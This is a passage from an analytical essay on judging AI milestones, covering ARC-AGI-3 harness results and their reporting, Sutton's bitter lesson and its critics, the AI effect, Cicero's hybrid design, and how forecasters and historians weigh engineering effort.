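4. It plans inside the program, plays the planned moves in the real game, and revises the program when something unexpected happens.

Moves inside the program are free, since only real actions count. This gives the method a large advantage under ARC-AGI-3's scoring. Results for one model on the same 25 public games let us compare its effect with that of memory:

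| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol | What the model gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Its earlier reasoning and summaries of older play | 38.3% |
| Schema | A procedure for investigating games, and tools to carry it out | 95.4% |

Memory added 25 points, and Schema scored 57 points higher still. That 57-point gap overstates how much the strategy alone helped. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, with the model on a higher setting, and kept the better result, the kind of selection Tao warned about. They could also study the public games while designing the harness, and they reported the score themselves.

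Several other harnesses reached similar scores. Retrodict scored 99.9% for $654. It requires the model to test each suspected rule against the recorded history before making a real move. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Nvidia's AVO harness scored 100% with Opus 5. Strands' own harness did almost as well with the same model and seems to contain less strategy. It saves the current board in one file and the history in another, and lets the model search both files and write scripts.

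Tools and memory don't guarantee a high score, though. OpenClaw, a general harness that ARC Prize adapted to play the games using memory and code execution, scored only 5.2% in May. The Duke harness, which also lets a model run programs over its record of the game, had scored ten times as much in March. The leaderboard doesn't list which model each used, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the harness.

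How general a harness is depends on how much of it somebody would have to rewrite for the next task. Retained reasoning and compaction help with any long conversation, so they need no rewriting, and OpenAI's customers already had them. Schema's procedure isn't tied to any particular game, but it depends on exact rules that a short program can capture. It should transfer to many puzzles and machines, but would be of little use for negotiating a contract. A harness that replays recorded moves doesn't transfer to any other task.

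### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize put the distinction into practice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, gives results with two harnesses. The *standard harness* is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The *provider adapter* uses the company's own way of managing a long conversation, including retained reasoning and compaction. The reasoning effort in the table is a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

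| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize therefore went from no harness to two about five weeks after OpenAI objected. It explains in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions". The standard harness shows how models compare when they all get the same minimal help, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. ARC Prize changed its mind about memory, but it still objects to harnesses that contain advice about the games.

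More reasoning raised the standard score by 24 points but barely changed the score with the adapter. Reasoning more at each move seems to make up for some of what the model has forgotten. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. That run would have had little private reasoning to retain, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from a fuller record of the game and of the model's own replies.

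TNW also traces how people misread the results. The comparison that spread, which TNW had published too, was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. With that harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months, a huge gain that a change of harness can't explain. The adapter added the remaining 37 points of Astra's 99.9%.

A third party could reasonably prefer either score. Someone choosing a model for long tasks should look at the adapter score, since customers get the adapter's features anyway. Someone comparing companies' models has reason to look at the standard score as well, because the adapter keeps reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and one company's adapter may be better than another's. The adapter score needs no extra discount for people supplying the solution, because preserving a model's own reasoning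 gives it no information about the game.

Astra also did on its own some of what Schema had made models do in July. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the board and planning. At the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that the best harness ideas would end up inside models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. If a result gets less credit because the harness supplied a strategy that is useful for many tasks, that discount may be out of date within months.

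It is harder to say whether Astra met Chollet's standard of handling tasks that its developers had not prepared for. Astra had not seen the semi-private games, but OpenAI could have trained it on similar ones. ARC Prize had called such training a form of overfitting, and neither of its harnesses can detect it.

The score also does not reflect cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, or roughly $20 per solved game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which made it more efficient by ARC Prize's measure, but it was about 17 times as expensive.

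### The scores at the end of 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* gives these ARC-AGI-3 scores for the leading models of the autumn:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | September 2 | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | 96.37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 100.00% |

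ARC Prize lists one score per entry and doesn't label the harness. The GPT-6 score is clearly the one with the adapter, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also needed an adapter for its 100%. The same list has GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, from before the adapter existed. Anyone reading down the column will therefore make the mismatched comparison TNW warned about.

ARC Prize had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency, on average, on private games it had not seen before. Eight months after the launch, several models have done this or come within a few points. With the adapter, the best models score too close to 100% for the test to separate them, so the standard harness now gives the more useful comparison.

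### When the model improves its own harness

Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness that the model, rather than a person, rewrites during play. The model can store memories, write reusable skills, create helper agents and revise its own prompt. In earlier tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, it started without hand-crafted tools or stored knowledge and got through the early and middle parts of the games. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, it scored 20.5% for $774.

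Suppose the model discovers after ten moves that red blocks push blue ones, and adds this to its prompt. If a developer had written the same sentence beforehand, it would be the kind of help ARC Prize wants to exclude. But the model learned it by playing the game, which is what the test is supposed to measure, so the discovery should count as the system's own. The developers contributed the software that let the model record and reuse it.

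Where the lesson came from matters more than who wrote the advice. Another entry on the community leaderboard, a-evolve, uses nine skills that software extracted from competition logs. Perhaps nobody wrote those skills by hand, but they are still domain-specific preparation because the system begins each new game with knowledge gained from other games of the same type.

Lessons carried from one test game to the next are harder to judge. They give the system practice that a newcomer wouldn't have. But ARC Prize's human testers played about nine games in a session, so most of them had some practice too.

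It is also worth checking whether a self-improving harness actually improves. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested this with the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro and prime-agent, a harness that can keep what it learns. Over a series of ARC-AGI-3 games, the model solved 25.8% of the levels alone and 65.8% with prime-agent. It still solved 65.8% when the researchers wiped what the harness had stored. They conclude that the harness contributed "its way of playing, not what it keeps". A separate set of games showed a hint of a benefit from keeping what the harness learned, but it disappeared after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

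In this case most of the credit for the extra 40 points belongs to the people who designed that way of playing, and to the model for being able to follow it. We can learn little from the experiment about the memory that the provider adapter preserves, because the adapter keeps a model's reasoning within a game. But wiping the stored lessons is an easy ablation, and developers who credit a model with improving its own harness could report it.

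### Purpose-built competition entries

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition with cash prizes, in which teams must publish their solutions. The entries run on the website Kaggle without internet access and on limited hardware, so teams can't use the large commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the entries as "purpose-built", and ARC Prize tries to keep such systems out of its official scores.

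Such systems led at first. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, a small neural network from Tufa Labs scored 12.58% on three hidden games, well above what any general model scored at the launch the following March. The network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and used these predictions to explore. The same team used a very different design to win the first prize of the 2026 contest, which covered entries up to the end of June. ARC Prize (2026) describes the design as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness.

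Tufa Labs also won the final ARC-AGI-3 competition, announced on December 4, with 72.56%. That score is far above those of the open models on ARC Prize's list, where DeepSeek's best model scored 5.81% in October, and well below those of the leading commercial models with their adapters. The winners were limited to hardware that a small company could afford. Under the cost framework, they probably belong on the Pareto front.

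*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper on another entry, attributes the difficulty of the games to perception rather than planning. ARC Prize had concluded from the Duke experiment that perception wasn't limiting frontier models. Both could be right, since a small model may have more trouble than a frontier model recognizing objects in a 64 by 64 grid of numbers.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes into a top entry. Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. It tests ideas about a game's rules with short runs of actions, and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files it can consult later. It doesn't adjust the model's parameters on the test games.

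Much of the work went into getting a 176-billion-parameter model to run on that card at all. Frieder removed parts of the network, stored many of the remaining parameters in three bits each, and trained the compressed model to behave like the original. A smaller model predicts the next words to speed up writing, and changes to the serving software avoid repeating work after each tool call. After six hours, one of his chosen entries also switches to parameters trained with reinforcement learning. He attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

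That conclusion resembles what Watson's builders found, and it suggests that a single discount for "engineering" is rather crude. The compression and the faster writing would help an agent that handles customer emails on cheap hardware as much as one that plays puzzles. The routine for testing a game's rules is more specialised, and training on recorded play may be more specialised still. If most of the score came from running a larger model on the card, the entry would be stronger evidence about efficient computing than about ARC-AGI-3, and little of the work would need repeating for another task. Frieder would have to remove the parts separately and in groups to find out where the score came from.

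## General arguments for and against discounting

Frieder's competition entry got its score through many pieces of engineering, and people will disagree about whether that should lower its credit. They usually appeal to general claims about how AI progresses, which we can test against the earlier cases.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes four observations about 70 years of AI research:

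1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, in which search and learning make use of more and more computing power.

His explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of computing can do little to improve a system except add knowledge to it, but far more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

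The essay is advice about what to work on, so it has no implications for credit without another premise. If the credit for a milestone should reflect how much further its methods can go, then a result that relies on hand-built knowledge deserves less credit than the same result from search and learning.

Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

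Go fits his account best, since AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and played better than the earlier versions that used them. Chess fits less well because Deep Blue contained so much chess knowledge. Stockfish's developers eventually discarded their hand-written evaluation, as he would have predicted, but they kept their hand-designed search rules.

Sutton's third observation has the weakest support. AlphaGo Master kept improving despite its built-in human knowledge, and such knowledge made KataGo's training faster. AlphaFold supports him better, since DeepMind dropped its protein-specific rigid pieces when it extended the system to drug molecules. Built-in knowledge may therefore limit the range of tasks a system can handle before it limits its skill at the original task.

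Sutton also admits that knowledge and computing need not conflict, but says they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other and researchers become attached to their approach. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, but that people who valued it tended to dismiss learning. This is a good reason to worry about how a field spends its time, but a weaker reason to discount a finished system, whose builders may have used both knowledge and computing.

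### Language models and the knowledge in their data

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel asked whether language models follow the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. In a later interview, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because their training scales enormously but is then limited by what people have written. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that he spoke at the university in May 2026 about his search for a design that minimises built-in human knowledge.

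Patel has since argued that the lesson favours techniques that make the best use of computing, not simply those that use the most. Language models do most of their computing after training, while serving customers, and learn nothing from it.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" can raise or lower a language model's credit, depending on whether text written by people counts as built-in knowledge. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), Anna Rogers points out that Sutton's warning was about researchers' domain knowledge and did not cover the contents of training data. A Go program can generate its own games, but a language model needs text that people have written. Rogers argues that scaling has therefore made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge. One of her examples is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. She says OpenAI had exclusive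 access to the benchmark's data when it reported its results. She also notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access, which weakens the example.

Her argument works better in some fields than in others, as she partly recognises. A model that advises customers has to learn what people want, and it can learn that only from people. In mathematics, AlphaProof could learn from any proof that Lean accepted, even if no one had written a similar proof before.

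The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a broader objection in *A Better Lesson*, within weeks of Sutton's essay. He argued that every successful AI system has needed a lot of human ingenuity, and that learning methods only move it into the design of the network, the training procedure, the chips and the data labels. By this argument, crediting a system for needing less of one kind of ingenuity is misleading, and we should compare everything each solution requires.

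Brooks's first example is convolution, which people designed so that a network would not have to learn separately that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. His second is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red. Engineers could build in the ability to recognise colours under different lighting, or create a huge labelled training set that teaches it. Brooks considers the second option "just as much building knowledge in" as the first.

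The market for training environments supports Brooks's prediction about data. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls it a "large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Brooks's prediction about hardware was less accurate. He expected every new learning problem to need new chips, as chess had for Deep Blue, but Google's TPUs were used for AlphaGo's match with Lee, for all three of AlphaZero's games and for training AlphaFold.

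Total effort also doesn't show whether the work has to be repeated. Convolution only had to be invented once to be useful for both photographs and Go boards, while labelled pictures of stop signs are useful for driving and not much else. Both took ingenuity, but only the labelling should lower a system's credit for generality, because it has to be redone for each new task. A commenter under Brooks's post sensibly suggested that builders add knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones, but admitted that it is not at all obvious how to do this.

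### The AI effect

The best-known argument against discounting is that people will always find some reason to do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Krašovec (2025) quotes her in *The AI effect today* and calls this habit the AI effect. Brooks has also complained that every time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation (quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*).

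As an argument about credit, it goes like this:

1. Before a machine can do a task, people regard the task as a sign of intelligence.
2. Once a machine can do it, they point to something about how the machine works and say that it doesn't count.
3. They can always find something, since every AI system is a computation that people built.
4. The objection would therefore have come whatever the machine had done, so it is no evidence against this particular system.

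Krašovec's main example is Go. Before 2016, he writes, people thought playing Go well took creative intuition. Afterwards, critics described it as a narrow puzzle, a closed environment with fixed rules, or something statistical analysis could handle. He replies that Lee Sedol's play also came from a physical process, the firing of billions of neurons, and nobody concludes that Lee was unintelligent. That is a good answer to critics who say AlphaGo only did statistics.

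But Krašovec doesn't show anyone changing their mind. He cites different people for the earlier and later views of Go, and the later critics may never have thought that Go required intuition. Their point that Go has fixed rules is also relevant to carry-over, whatever their motives.

Inattention is easier to document. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 convinced people in a Turing test that it was human, and that this "barely made the news". The piece summarises Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, in which a friend of the writer suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that the evidence is already clear.

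Old successes may also lose the name of AI for a more innocent reason. David Chapman's Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* observes that people use "AI" for software that might be amazing but that nobody quite understands. Once engineers can use a method routinely, they stop calling it AI. Hash tables, a standard way of storing data for quick lookup, were once an advanced AI technique. Losing the label this way is almost a sign of success, and it doesn't require anyone to deny what the method achieved.

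The best reply to the AI effect is to fix a criterion beforehand and apply it to every system. The 2016 survey limited how many games a Go program could train on, and Brundage said before the match with Lee which results would raise his estimate of AlphaGo, so nobody can accuse them of inventing a condition after seeing who won. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about artificial general intelligence, similarly asks for a stated test, a comparison group and a position on how much human help is allowed. It rejects any definition that a developer could meet on a narrow set of tasks it chose itself.

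A fixed criterion can still turn out to be a bad one. Many people thought that a machine good enough to beat the chess champion would be intelligent in other ways, and Deep Blue showed that it need not be. It is reasonable for them to revise their criterion in response. *Summits and Goalposts* calls such discoveries "false summits" and distinguishes them from moved goalposts by how critics respond. Honest critics build new tests and make new predictions instead of only looking for reasons to keep their old conclusion. By this standard, Marcus did fairly well on AlphaZero, because he made a prediction about what would happen when DeepMind removed more knowledge, even though he was wrong about the rules.

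A critic who revises a criterion should also apply it to the systems they like. If perfect rules and unlimited practice lower AlphaGo's credit for carry-over, they must lower TD-Gammon's as well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should then get a similar discount, since Lean could check every step. A critic who says that AlphaGo isn't intelligent because it isn't conscious is using a test that Deep Blue and GPT-6 presumably also fail, so the test can't measure the progress between those two systems.

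### No natural zero

Some people object to any exact discount, however fairly we apply it. Such a discount would subtract what the builders supplied and leave what the system did by itself. Calculating it would require a baseline system with nothing built in, and no such system exists. Even a network with random parameters has a structure and a training procedure that somebody chose, as Marcus said of AlphaZero. The size of the discount therefore depends on which baseline we choose.

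Humans aren't a baseline free of built-in structure either, since evolution gave our brains a good deal of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human intelligence is fully general and says that AI could be groundbreaking without being general. That is a reason to give specialised systems like AlphaFold full credit for what they achieve.

Sutton goes further in his interview with Patel, claiming that when a neural network handles new situations well, "The researchers did it." He argues that training only makes a network solve the problems it is given. If several solutions work on those problems, nothing in the training procedure favors one that also works on new problems. In his view, people try different designs until they find one that generalizes. If he is right, the builders deserve credit even for abilities that look like the system's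 own.

This would be a serious difficulty if we needed a percentage, but we can often compare systems without one:

$$\text{built-in structure} = \text{what the next task can reuse} + \text{what somebody must replace}$$

We don't have to measure the first part to compare the second, which was clearly smaller for AlphaZero than for Deep Blue. The second part can also be zero, if a system can do the next task without further work by anyone. The same applies to Sutton's point about researchers. If they found a design that carries over to a hundred tasks, they don't have to find it again for each one.

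Which system is easier to adapt depends on the next task. Watson was easier to adapt to another set of factual questions than AlphaZero would have been, while AlphaZero was easier to adapt to shogi. Neither is more general in every respect, so anyone who calls one more general should specify the tasks they mean.

It also matters whether we count computing as well as human work. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out to Patel that MuZero was a general way to train specialists, since each game needed its own training run. When Patel raised this, Sutton answered that DeepMind had not been trying to make one agent for all the games. Still, the method looks very easy to move to a new game if we count only human work, and less so if we include the computing.

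### What Cicero's modules prove

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before they all move at once. A program therefore has to persuade people as well as plan. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system and filters that blocked unsuitable messages.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis took Cicero's design as support for hybrid AI, which combines learning with hand-built structure. An AI safety researcher made a similar point in an online discussion, writing that people had assembled several specialised engines by hand. One might conclude from Cicero's success and its many modules that learning alone isn't enough for tasks like Diplomacy.

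The writer Gwern Branwen answered that the modules prove little, because hand-engineering can improve almost any system. However good a large network is, somebody can add a useful part to it and then credit the part. We can put his point as a comparison of probabilities. Suppose builders would certainly add modules to a system that needed them, and would do so 90% of the time if modules were merely helpful. Then seeing modules gives us

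$$\frac{P(\text{modules} \mid \text{necessary})}{P(\text{modules} \mid \text{merely helpful})} = \frac{1}{0.9} \approx 1.1$$

which should hardly change anyone's mind. Branwen also pointed to the computing. Meta had used 128 to 256 GPUs to adapt the language model, which three years earlier would have been among the largest ever trained. He said he would count Cicero as a victory for hybrids only if it had used nothing that was unavailable in 2015.

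That condition seems too strict. A system may need both a large modern language model and a hand-built planner, in which case an older model would fail, and so would the new one alone. Branwen also took the fact that the filters removed only 15.5% of the messages as a sign that they were not very important. But that share doesn't measure how many games the filters saved, since in Diplomacy a single message that reveals a planned attack could be disastrous.

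To settle the question, someone would have to remove the modules one at a time and in groups, or replace the whole system with a simpler one. Branwen expects most hybrids to be replaced eventually, as larger and often simpler systems overtake them. ARC-AGI-3 gave him a quick example, when GPT-6 Astra did some of what the Schema harness had made earlier models do, but without the harness. But his prediction gives no date, and Stockfish's search rules still work after several rounds of learned systems.

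The two also disagreed about generative adversarial networks, image generators that train two networks against each other. The safety researcher credited their success to a clever combination of two parts. Branwen replied that earlier versions of the idea had achieved little without enough computing power, and that very different designs later produced equally good pictures once people trained them at a similar scale. The researcher objected that people had kept improving every design while scaling it up, so these comparisons can't rule out human cleverness as part of the explanation. He thought both sides could explain Cicero after the fact. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to use Cicero as evidence for either side.

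### Effort, surprise and growth

Brundage's argument about AlphaGo's large team has the same structure as Branwen's about modules. It is sound, but it only concerns how surprising the result was, and an unsurprising result can still be important. If a thousand people spend a year on a system that diagnoses a disease correctly, patients get the same diagnosis as they would from a system that one student built in a weekend. The team's size may make us doubt that anyone will do the same for the next disease, but it gives us no reason to doubt the first diagnosis.

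A forecaster also has to consider whether effort will keep growing. Suppose each milestone takes twice as much effort as the one before. If total effort doubles every year, a new milestone arrives every year. If effort grows by only 20% a year, the wait is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.2} \approx 3.8 \text{ years}$$

The methods could be equally good in both cases. Someone who discounted the milestones because effort was rising quickly would have forecast too little progress for as long as the rise continued. But the rise can't continue forever. If OpenAI spends $19 billion on research computing in 2026, five more doublings would bring that spending to about $600 billion a year. On the other hand, later developers may need much less effort than the first team did, as KataGo showed.

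Khurram Javed, who works with Sutton, raises a harder problem in the interview with Sequoia Capital. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that learn mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator and correct it whenever it differed from real roads. If every task needs a team like that, AI can only learn tasks for which somebody can hire a team. He also asked who would produce the artificial training data if all the engineers at the leading laboratories went on holiday. This question is useful for any milestone, because any work that would stop without the engineers is work that people still have to repeat.

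If models can do part of the work, as a language model did when it wrote AlphaProof's practice statements, less would stop than Javed suggests. Patel put a stronger version of this argument to Sutton. If AI systems become good researchers, their number could grow as fast as computing does, and it might then make sense to have them handcraft a solution for every task. Sutton was sceptical, but he also described the bitter lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that might not apply to the next 70 years. A discount for needing a lot of effort would matter much less if that effort no longer had to come from people.

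### Why a forecaster and a historian can disagree

A forecaster and a historian of methods might agree on everything that went into a milestone and still adjust its credit differently. The forecaster wants to know what AI systems will be able to do and when, while the historian wants to know which ideas made the result possible.

Chapman traces many arguments about progress in AI to a mixture of standards. The field borrows its criteria from science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy, design and spectacle, and these have no common scale. A paper may report that a system got a certain percentage right without explaining why. That might be enough for a forecaster, who can extend a trend without fully understanding it, but a historian needs ablations and comparisons with older methods. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise says that its criteria should carry different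 weights for forecasting.

| Input | Forecaster | Historian of methods |
|---|---|---|
| A larger team or computer | Discount if spending can't keep growing | Discount by what older methods would have gained from the same resources |
| Knowledge of one task | Expect less success on other tasks | Credit the people who supplied it, and ask whether the system needed it |
| Human data that rivals also had | Expect less success where no such data exist | No discount when comparing the rivals |
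| A harness with a general strategy | Little discount if models will soon do without it | Credit the harness's designers |

Someone forecasting AlphaGo's match with Lee in March 2016, for example, had no reason to discount the hardware, since DeepMind was going to use it. A historian comparing AlphaGo's methods with darkforest's would have wanted to see both programs run on the same machine.

Using the wrong discount had worse consequences with GPT-3. OpenAI had trained a standard design with far more computing power, so a historian could reasonably give the company little credit for a new architecture. A forecaster who discounted GPT-3 for the same reason in 2020 would have missed much of what happened next, because laboratories kept adding computing power.
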